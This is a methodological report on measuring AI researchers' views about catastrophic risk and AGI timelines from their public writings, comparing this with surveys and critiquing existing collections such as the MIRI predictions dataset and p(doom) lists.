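# Measuring where AI researchers stand from their public writings

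## What is measured, and why writings might be used instead of a survey

Policymakers and journalists often want to know what share of AI researchers think AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and when researchers expect AI to match human abilities. One way to find out is to survey them. Another is to read their existing essays, talks, posts and signed letters, and record the position each person takes. Political scientists have long used the second method to study parties. *Treating words as data with error* (Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov, 2009) describes hand-coded election manifestos as the discipline's main source on party positions across countries and years. Work on AI researchers is patchier, and most claims about what they think rest on a survey or on hand-picked quotations.

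Survey results can support very different accounts of what AI researchers think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers in mid-2024 which one thing about AI worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk. An editor could cite the first survey for the headline "nearly half of AI researchers see a real chance of extinction" and the second for "hardly any AI researchers worry about extinction". The findings don't contradict each other, since a person can put 10% on extinction and still worry more about misinformation. In November 2026,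 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported another survey, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People who give very different probabilities of extinction could share that view on policy.

### Asking and reading

A survey asks everyone the same question. Its makers choose the wording, draw names from a list and can promise anonymity. Answering takes little time, so people who would never write an essay about extinction may still fill in a number. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from the research group behind the 2023 survey, adds that most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions, so their views on any one question are unlikely to affect who answers.

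Most people invited to take a survey do not answer. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 opened the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260, about 4% of those invited. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which they would give human-level AI a 50% chance, and others for the probability that it would arrive by certain fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in one group and 34 in the other. A survey run today also can't directly record what researchers thought in 2015.

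Writings do better on several of these points. They carry a date and a name, so anyone can check the coding against the original. They often give reasons, which a numerical survey answer does not. They also exist for past years and include people who ignore or refuse surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey. According to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* in Scientific American, he read the questions and declined because he thought that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The survey therefore has no answers from him, but the article records his argument under his name. A coder can start from that argument, although it doesn't show how large he thinks the risk is.

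*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a framework for the errors in research on online behaviour, calls such material nonreactive, meaning that people produce it without a researcher's question in front of them, and usually without knowing that anyone will study it. They are therefore not tempted to please an interviewer. But the person doing the study has no control over the question, and may misread a remark made in a setting they know little about. It would be a stretch to call AI researchers' public writing unprompted in any wider sense, because employers, funders, colleagues and reporters all read it.

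Writings are also volunteered, and people volunteer some views more readily than others. In a thought experiment from AI Impacts, ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have reason to mention it, so someone collecting predictions from the books will find only the early ones. When AI Impacts compared surveys with volunteered statements from similar groups, the survey dates were zero to two decades later. The group called the comparison rough, and it is old enough to be listed in AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, which is complete to April 2017, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size today.

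Coverage is also uneven. One researcher posts every week and another wrote a single paragraph in 2019, so a count of texts mostly measures who writes a lot. Events make coverage more uneven. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and within days Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected similar warnings from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. The posts are dated and attributable, and they appeared too quickly for a survey to have captured the reaction as it happened. But most of them are replies to one alarming thread, and Zeteo was looking for people who agreed with it.

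### Who counts, and what counts as a view

This report uses five terms to distinguish these problems. The *population* is the group of researchers whose views the study aims to describe. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the study selects people. The two rarely match. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready list of AI researchers, so they built one from the author lists on preprint-server papers. A *statement* is a dated passage in a researcher's own public words that bears on the question. The *expressed position* is the view that a researcher's public statements convey. The *held position* is the view the same person would report in private, with nothing to gain or lose.

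The claim that "60% of AI researchers think AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe" could come from the following study, in which every number is invented. The population is everyone who presented work at a major machine-learning conference in the past two years. The frame is a list of 8,000 authors from the main programmes of three conferences. Only 400 of them have made a statement about the risk in an essay, talk or post, and 240 of those 400 call it serious.

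| What changes (all numbers invented) | Call the risk serious | Researchers coded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 | 400 | 60% |
| Population: research staff at four AI companies | 160 | 200 | 80% |
| Sampling frame: workshop authors join the list | 420 | 600 | 70% |
| Statement: a signature on a letter about the risk also counts | 740 | 900 | 82% |
| Position: held instead of expressed | 260 | 400 | 65% |

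The workshops in this example include several on AI safety, which add 200 writers, 180 of them worried. The letter adds 500 people who had written nothing else, all on the same side, because people can sign a letter only to support it. In private, 40 people who sounded relaxed in print are worried, and 20 who sounded worried are not. Every share in the table is calculated correctly, but a careless writer could report any of them as the figure for "AI researchers".

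A survey's result can change greatly with the population surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) took a question from the 2023 survey, about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, and put it to the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, against 5% among the AI researchers. People who choose to spend an evening hearing about existential risk are an unusual group, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. The question also had an extra qualification, the answers came in ranges, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

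### Timelines, p(doom) and the words inside them

A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It needs to specify both the level and the probability. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from their survey gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone with that forecast could honestly write "it might be here by 2027" or "I expect it around 2047", and a coder who recorded only the dates would mistake these for forecasts that differ by twenty years.

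The level matters even more. The same survey had a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for that was 2116, almost seventy years later, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The wording may have affected the answers, or respondents may think of tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. A coder who treats "human-level AI", "full automation" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as synonyms could introduce an error larger than most of the disagreements under study.

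AGI is the worst of these terms because it is used often and rarely defined. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, but the survey did not define the term, and they warn that the answers depend on what each person took it to mean. Anyone coding texts has to write down what level of ability counts as AGI before reading any of them, and decide how to handle a passage that gives a date for "AGI" without indicating what it means. Leaving the passage out loses data, while guessing attributes the coder's own definition to the researcher.

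*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports published figures from effectively zero to the 99.9% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. The estimates also vary in their deadlines and conditions. Respondents to the 2023 survey answered one question on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and another, about extinction from future AI advances, without that assumption. A person who doubts that the technology will ever arrive should answer the two differently.

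Figures that look alike may not be comparable. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a reasonable estimate for extinction, as Zeteo reported. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Recording all three as 10% would hide that Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums, that Hinton gave an estimate, and that Hubinger's figure covers only the years to 2036. Other statements have no number. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.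 That is plainly a warning, but it could mean 2% or 40%, and losing control of AI is a different event from extinction.

### Where the errors come from

Sen and colleagues, following survey methodology, separate errors in measuring each person from errors in generalising to the population. With public writings, coding error and the gap between the positions people express and those they hold affect the measurement of each person, while selection bias affects the generalisation. Each of these three sources of error needs separate treatment.

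*Coding error* is the difference between what a text conveys and what the coder writes down. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI posted, in the same week as Hubinger, that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction but saw a number of ways AI could go poorly for humanity, and he called the current pace terrifying. One coder might enter "serious risk" and another "no position", and both could defend the choice. Signed letters invite a different mistake. More than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could slow frontier AI if risks outpace human oversight, as Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reported. A coder who marks every signatory as expecting a catastrophe has gone well beyond what they signed. (Nor does working for an AI company make someone a researcher, which is a problem for the sampling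 frame.)

*Selection bias* arises when the people a study observes differ from the people it doesn't observe on the thing it measures. In the invented example, 7,600 of the 8,000 authors had said nothing. The true share who thought the risk serious could be anywhere from 3%, if none of those 7,600 thought so, to 98%, if all of them did. The 60% figure for those who wrote is not enough by itself to narrow that range.

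AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI. Similarly, a commenter under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* observed that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Both points matter a great deal for predicting when AGI will come. But in a study of what AI researchers think, correcting for their optimism would be a mistake, because it is part of what the study is measuring. Their optimism leads to error when the study observes only the most optimistic researchers, or when a reader takes the views of safety leaders for those of the whole field.

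What researchers write may differ from what they believe, and this *gap between expressed and held positions* remains even if every researcher writes and coders read every text correctly. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear among themselves. This is one former employee's account of other people's conversations, though Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, described the worry as common among her peers. A smaller piece of evidence is a comment under *Existential risk from AI survey results* by a respondent who had put 65% on outcomes to which they expected reputable members of their community to give only 10%. The respondent felt odd about this but gave their true figures because they believed the survey was anonymous.

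Both accounts suggest that people tone their fears down in public. Others suspect that people play them up, because talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. Drake Thomas of Anthropic felt the need to deny this in the same week. The pressure probably differs from person to person. For example, an executive has to face investors, while an independent writer may have readers who came for alarm. Researchers therefore cannot assume that these distortions cancel out, or remove them by collecting more public texts from the same people.

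## Existing collections of public statements and how they were made

People have collected public statements about the future of AI for well over a decade, and anyone planning a new collection can learn from their mistakes. To judge a collection, a reader needs to know who was eligible, what counted as a statement, who did the coding, whether a second coder agreed, and what the compilers concluded. The well-known collections include some of this information, but none gives a figure for agreement between coders.

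### The MIRI predictions dataset

The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned about advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect predictions about AI. They searched the literature and found 257 made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and left other kinds of prediction, such as scenarios and plans, for later papers.

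Anyone whose prediction turned up in the search was eligible. The 95 predictions came from computer scientists, philosophers, journalists and Stuart Armstrong himself, who predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207. The paper describes the search as systematic but gives no search terms, so readers can't tell which researchers it missed.

Kaj Sotala sorted the predictions into categories, and Armstrong alone reduced each one to a single year. Armstrong put the data online along with a second version that left out his estimates. He asked readers to use the second version, set their rules in advance, and tell him their results whether or not they matched his. This is a sensible way to test a coding and takes little effort, but the paper relied on one coder without such a test.

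Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. Experts and non-experts also seemed to predict alike, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%) putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved predictions of when AI would arrive. They also rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the person's expected death.

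AI Impacts later cleaned the data, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists what it removed:

- Summary results from large surveys, each of which had gone in as one prediction. A survey median is not one person's public statement, and entering it as one gives all the respondents together the weight of a single essayist.
- Entries that appeared to record the same prediction from different sources.
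- Predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart. Without this rule a frequent forecaster counts several times, though somebody who changed their mind over a longer period can still appear twice.
- Data that somebody seemed to have gathered in a biased way, where AI Impacts could not correct the bias.
- Predictions that did not seem to be about general AI.

AI Impacts also fixed typing errors and added some predictions that the original search had missed. The total still fell from 95 to 65, so it must have deleted more than 30. It kept the deleted rows on a separate sheet, most with an explanation, so anyone who disagrees with a deletion can put the row back.

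All this had little effect on the typical date. The median of Armstrong's estimates stayed at 2030, while the mean, which a few extreme predictions can strongly influence, went from 2040 to 2046. Reading the statements differently had a larger effect. When AI Impacts recorded the year from which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, the median was 2037.

### A misread spreadsheet column

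A worse problem with the finding about experts was that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. AI Impacts worked out that Armstrong and Sotala had probably used the column recording how each person had arrived at the prediction. Its possible values were causal model, non-causal model, outside view, philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, restatement and unclear.

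The label "Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who offered their own intuition without further argument and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. 62 rows had this label and 33 did not, which matches the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper. Sotala thought the label must have been used to separate the two groups, and both authors accepted that the finding rested on an error.

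An AI researcher who used a model to support a predicted date counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who cited researchers counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on one occasion and not on another. Marcus Hutter, an AI professor, was among the non-experts, and Brad Darrach, a journalist, was among the experts.

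AI Impacts saw only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, without checking everyone carefully, so the label and real expertise overlapped a good deal. The comparison may still be somewhat informative, but the finding that the two groups looked alike is best treated as withdrawn. Putting people in the wrong group tends to make two groups look more alike, and with only 33 rows on the non-expert side, a few wrong labels could hide a real difference. Withdrawing the finding does not show that experts predict better. The findings about lifespans and the wide spread of dates do not depend on the labels in the same way.

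AI Impacts did not have time to sort everyone into experts and non-experts and repeat the test, but it did have another grouping, which separated AGI researchers (who work specifically on general AI), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. The medians below, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, cover predictions made since 2000 and use the "more likely than not" reading. The percentages come from a new analysis that Armstrong supplied after the error was discovered, and they also include predictions from before 2000.

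| Group | People since 2000 | Median year | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Grace (2015) reports in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If the two groups are pooled as "experts", changing the mix can move the median by almost two decades. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others", so that finding from the original paper held, although he called the data incredibly sparse.

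The new grouping also has weaknesses. A colleague of Grace's did most of it, using his own knowledge of the people and some online searches. He didn't think he had looked at the predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them. Grace also suspected that his sense of who was a futurist depended on how confident the person sounded about futuristic technology. If so, the futurists' dates are early partly because of how he selected people for the group. With six people in the group, one or two such choices would be enough to matter.

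### Choosing people for their opinions

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander listed twelve counterexamples to Popular Science's claim that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. His list, published on Slate Star Codex as *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, also responded to other articles that kept quoting the same few sceptics. It includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

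Alexander's list includes only prestigious AI researchers who had made "multiple strong statements" about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a near-term singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human intelligence. The list doesn't show how common such views are among eminent researchers, because it would look the same whether he had found these twelve among fifty or five thousand.

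Although Alexander searched on one side only, the list still serves its original purpose, because one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher worries about superintelligence. Grace (2017) makes a similar point in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. She writes that a good collection of quotes can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, but that she found it hard to see the distribution of opinion without knowing how many names there are in total and which kinds of view get published. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* concedes that surveys represent the field better, but argues that leading developers will often understand the technology best and may know more about what is going on in the industry. That is a good reason to read their arguments closely, but it doesn't help in counting how many researchers hold each view.

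Some of the twelve are better counterexamples than others. Russell's entry quotes his own website at length. Hans Moravec's uses a bookseller's description of his book, according to which he expects machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomes it. He qualifies because the list accepts anyone who expected a near-term singularity, whether or not it worried them. Murray Shanahan's entry also relies on a blurb, for a book that had not yet come out. A strict coder would not accept either blurb as a statement because it is not in the researcher's own words. The list also includes Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were both dead by 2015, when Alexander wrote. Their entries are evidence that the worry is old, but not of what the field thought at that time.

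Alexander went on to argue that sceptics and believers disagree less than the press suggested. He had some support from Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI lab and probably the best-known sceptic, who had said that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for precautions. Within days, Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, called the post a comprehensive review and summed it up as showing that AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into the risks is good. This appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works on such risks and some of whose people had helped Alexander with the post. The summary rested on quotations from fewer than twenty prominent people, most of whom Alexander had selected for their views, though it may well have been true.

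In the same post, Alexander used an outdated prediction as evidence. To show that people who worry about AI don't necessarily expect it soon, he noted that the latest date in the MIRI table was Armstrong's own, but Armstrong had already disowned that date when he released the table.

### Interviewing a random sample

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them through a random draw from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through outside recommendations.

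The sampling frame is therefore clear, unlike that of the MIRI dataset. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of invitees replied, and thought this favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare, or people who wanted the payment. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it gave people no obvious reason to accept or refuse because of their views on it.

The *AI Risk Discussions* transcripts come from interviews, not public writings, but sorting an hour of talk into categories is much like coding an essay. The announcement of the website (2023) credits Sam Huang with tagging the transcripts and Maheen Shermohammed with the quantitative analysis. Huang did most of the tagging alone, with help and occasional corrections from Gates. Nobody checked all the tags a second time.

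The project reported that 75% of participants said at some point that humanity would achieve advanced AI, and that 22% thought it never would. Of that 75%, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer, so these shares add up to more than 100%.

The 75% and 22% figures depend on how the analysis classified people who contradicted themselves. Thirty participants said at some point that advanced AI would never happen, and nine of them also said at some point that it would. The summary counts those nine as believers. Counting them as doubters would have changed the figures to 66% and 31%.

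This mattered even more for the question about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Gates asked whether it was a sound argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers wanted, and that this is dangerous. At some point 55 people called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 of the 95 who responded did both. When the analysis compared groups, it counted anyone who had ever called the argument valid as accepting it, which produced a majority in favour. Counting anyone who had ever called it invalid as rejecting it would have produced a majority against. People change their minds when they think aloud, and also when they write about AI over several years, so the rule for handling contradictions should be set before anyone sees how it affects the result.

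The interviews may also have changed the views they recorded. Gates presented participants with arguments for AI risk and asked for their reactions. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51% of respondents said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

Other researchers can recode the material, since 83 participants agreed to share anonymised transcripts. Anonymity probably made people franker, but it prevents anyone from comparing what a participant said in the interview with what the same person has published. Only two participants, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, allowed Gates to release their transcripts under their names.

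### Lists of p(doom)

A list of p(doom) figures looks like the easiest dataset to build, because each researcher has already supplied the number. The list can include only people who have given a number, so it leaves out objectors like Thomas Dietterich.

Some lists are barely datasets. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* comes from a group that campaigns to stop AI companies from risking catastrophe. It mixes AI researchers with a co-founder of LinkedIn, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, PauseAI's own founder and several survey averages. It also includes the risk of death from a gunshot wound to the chest and from a round of Russian roulette for comparison. PauseAI acknowledges that the definitions and time horizons differ, so the values shouldn't be averaged, even without those two comparisons.

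AI Impacts took more care with *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, which has 25 estimates from 15 people, most of them working on AI safety. For each estimate, it lists the year, the source, exactly what the person was estimating, and whether a more recent figure exists. These details matter when one person gives several estimates. In 2019, the safety researcher Adam Gleave put the chance of AI causing a significant risk of harm at 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount, and 10–20% in the best case. A list with one number per person would include only one of these estimates, and readers wouldn't know the others existed.

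The AI Impacts list is still a draft, which AI Impacts calls very incomplete, and nobody has changed it since December 2023. One entry cites a Slack channel and a private conversation, which readers can't check. Several people on the list had warned that their figures were quick guesses or varied from day to day.

*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, is meant to record reasons as well as numbers. It sorts people into four groups by whether they think external controls on AI will be enough. It also marks those who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced systems, which is useful to readers who suspect that such people can't speak freely. But deciding what someone thinks about external controls takes much more judgement than copying a percentage, and the list includes no rules for doing so.

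Probability estimates tend to lose their definitions when they are copied from one list to another. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) takes several p(doom) figures from Wikipedia and presents them as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. It lists Paul Christiano at 50%, but he gave roughly that probability to humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and only about 20% to extinction. AI Impacts lists a 2019 estimate by Christiano that the future is 10% worse in expectation because people fail to align AI.

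The paper also lists Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, while other reports put him at 10%. At a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said his independent impression was more than 50%, but his estimate all things considered was 10–20%. A codebook needs a rule for which of these to record as his position.

### Sorting experts into doctrines

The p(doom) figures are a small part of Amadori and colleagues' paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which sorts expert statements into three "doctrines". The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, probably with fatal results. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much of the work people do without ending civilisation or overturning the political order.

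The paper draws on essays, interviews, posts and signed letters. It does not explain who counted as an expert or how the authors found the statements, and it has no codebook. Two of its four authors work at the AI company Conjecture and two at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence and keeps its own collection of warnings, *AI Industry Leaders*. These affiliations are a good reason to want written rules, though they don't prove bias.

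Two coders who had to put Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under one doctrine could easily choose differently. Amadori and colleagues write that his essay about AI's benefits can be taken to embody the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect no catastrophe like human extinction. They also cite another of his essays for the dominance doctrine, and report that he puts the chance of doom at 10–25%. He and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, which the paper treats as reflecting the extinction doctrine.

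The paper states that many experts do not fit neatly into one category, and it makes no claim about how many hold each view. Its categories are better suited to classifying arguments than people. Researchers could use them as a first draft of a codebook for a new study, provided that coders may assign one person to several categories or to none.

### Following the same forecasters over time

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, avoids many of these problems by including only people who have published at least two precise forecasts of AGI, with confidence intervals and similar definitions. Thirteen people qualified, including Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The chart also has lines for FutureSearch itself and the prediction site Metaculus.

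These rules remove the need to guess what year "during this century" means. Each person's later forecast is compared with their own earlier one, so a change in who is sampled can't cause a shift, as it could in a comparison of the MIRI predictions from the 1990s with those from the 2000s.

The shared definition of AGI is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the thirteen, and the author alone judged who was close enough to it. Comparing one person's date with another's is therefore risky. Comparing the same person's dates over time is less risky, as long as that person kept to the same definition.

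Between 2023 and 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier, though some, such as Tamay Besiroglu, did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The entry rule leaves out many famous people in AI because, as FutureSearch notes, most of them don't make specific predictions, and those who do seldom update them. Someone who published a forecast in 2023 and still agrees with it may see no reason to publish another, so the chart probably has too many people who changed their minds. Several of the thirteen are better known as forecasters than as AI researchers. FutureSearch prefers them because it thinks they have the best track records, but it shows no scores to support this.

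FutureSearch also rounded the date of each forecast to one of four, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025". This makes the claim about early 2026 hard to check from the chart, and FutureSearch does not say how many people changed their forecasts in those months.

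## Choosing the researchers and gathering their texts

Most of the collections described above started from statements and then noted who had made them. Vael Gates started from people, drawing names at random from conference submissions, and a study of public writings should do the same. A search for statements about AI risk finds only people who have made one. It gives some idea of the ratio of worried to unworried writers, but not of how many researchers have said nothing. A study that starts from a list of names can count those researchers too, because they are the people on the list for whom the search found nothing.

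Research on where AI researchers work shows how much this can matter. Several well-known Chinese-born researchers have left the United States for China in recent years, and their departures made the news. Anyone who collected such stories would think that a great many people were leaving, because newspapers don't report on those who stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with a sample of authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. They looked at the 100 researchers in it who were of Chinese origin and worked at US institutions at the time, and checked where each one worked six years later. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

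For *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025), Brooks picked about 50 Twitter accounts by hand, used data on who follows whom to find more, and had an AI model score each account on the quality and quantity of its posts about AI. This is a reasonable way to map the people who discuss AI most, which was the aim. But the scoring removes researchers who rarely post about AI, and the 50 starting accounts influence which others are included. The share of worried people among the accounts therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the share among researchers.

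Researchers who haven't written about a subject probably hold different views from those who have. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, and only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. People who publish on a subject have usually thought about it, so a collection that starts from texts is likely to overstate how concerned researchers are.

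### Which list to draw from

Most studies sample people who have recently published papers. Grace and colleagues took about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five leading conferences and one journal. Such a list covers people who publish at competitive peer-reviewed venues, including many doctoral students. It leaves out engineers who build AI systems without writing papers, and anyone whose employer keeps their work secret. Adding more conferences of the same kind may not change the results much, since respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the sample as a whole.

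O'Donovan and colleagues' preprint list is much broader, with 165,226 authors from 43,325 articles. It includes scientists in other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Whether they belong depends on the population being studied. A policymaker who asks what "AI researchers" think may not mean an astronomer who once used a neural network to sort galaxies.

Whichever papers the list comes from, the sample should be drawn from individual people, not papers. An author with twelve papers appears on the list twelve times, and unless someone merges the duplicates, that author is twelve times as likely to be sampled as an author with one. Merging is tricky because different people share a name, and many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters.

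Staff of the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, are harder to list. Some can be found through the author lists on the companies' own papers. The Hoover Institution identified 356 researchers from seven papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek. This works only where a company publishes its research and credits the researchers. Google DeepMind has introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to Fortune (2026), so someone there could do important work for most of a year without appearing on any conference list. Company blogs and networking sites can fill some of the gaps, though they over-represent staff who like to be visible.

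Laboratory staff also move often. Fortune cites an estimate that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) recounts that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, in the summer of 2026 and was reported within days to be rejoining OpenAI. A study should record everyone's employer on one fixed date, or the same person could count as staff of two laboratories. It also needs a rule for people with two jobs, since AI World notes that many leading NeurIPS authors now hold posts at both a university and a major laboratory. One simple rule is to count anyone with a paid laboratory post as laboratory staff, because the employer may limit what they say in public.

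Databases of papers often have incomplete information about authors' affiliations. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and found that the country of an author's institution was frequently missing. It filled some gaps from the authors' general profiles, which are less likely to show where an author worked at the time of the paper. The dataset should therefore record the source of each affiliation.

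A list of the most cited researchers is short and quick to search, and most people on it have probably said something about AI's future. It represents influence within the field, but it leaves out nearly all junior researchers and favours people whose best-known work is old, because citations accumulate. The choice of ranking also greatly affects who is included. Only 20 researchers in a global top 100 reported by Zhang (2025) were based in the United States. Anyone who uses such a list should publish the formula behind it.

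Lists of AI risk experts are a poor source for a representative sample of AI researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, of whom 99% had worked on AI risk for at least two years and only nine were at frontier AI companies. These experts are a good group to ask which risks deserve priority, but their level of concern, like that of AI safety leaders, is weak evidence of how concerned the whole field is.

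For most questions about "AI researchers", it is probably best to sample recent conference authors and laboratory staff separately, remove duplicates, and report the two groups side by side.

### Researchers who write in Chinese

A study that reads only English will miss much of the field. China produced 35.91% of AI publications in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an estimate that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Yet in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China. The survey was available only in English and sampled people who had published papers in English.

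China's share of a conference also depends on the counting method. South China Morning Post's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) reports computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's analysis of ICLR, another leading conference. When every institution received full credit for each paper it contributed to, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32%. When institutions shared the credit for each paper, both had about 28%. Both methods measure credit for papers, but a study of opinions needs a count of people.

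Leaving out texts written in Chinese could bias the results. In all three surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers who earned their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who earned theirs in North America. If the same is true of people who write in Chinese, an English-only study will make the field's timelines look too long. This is uncertain, because many researchers who studied in Asia now work and write in the United States.

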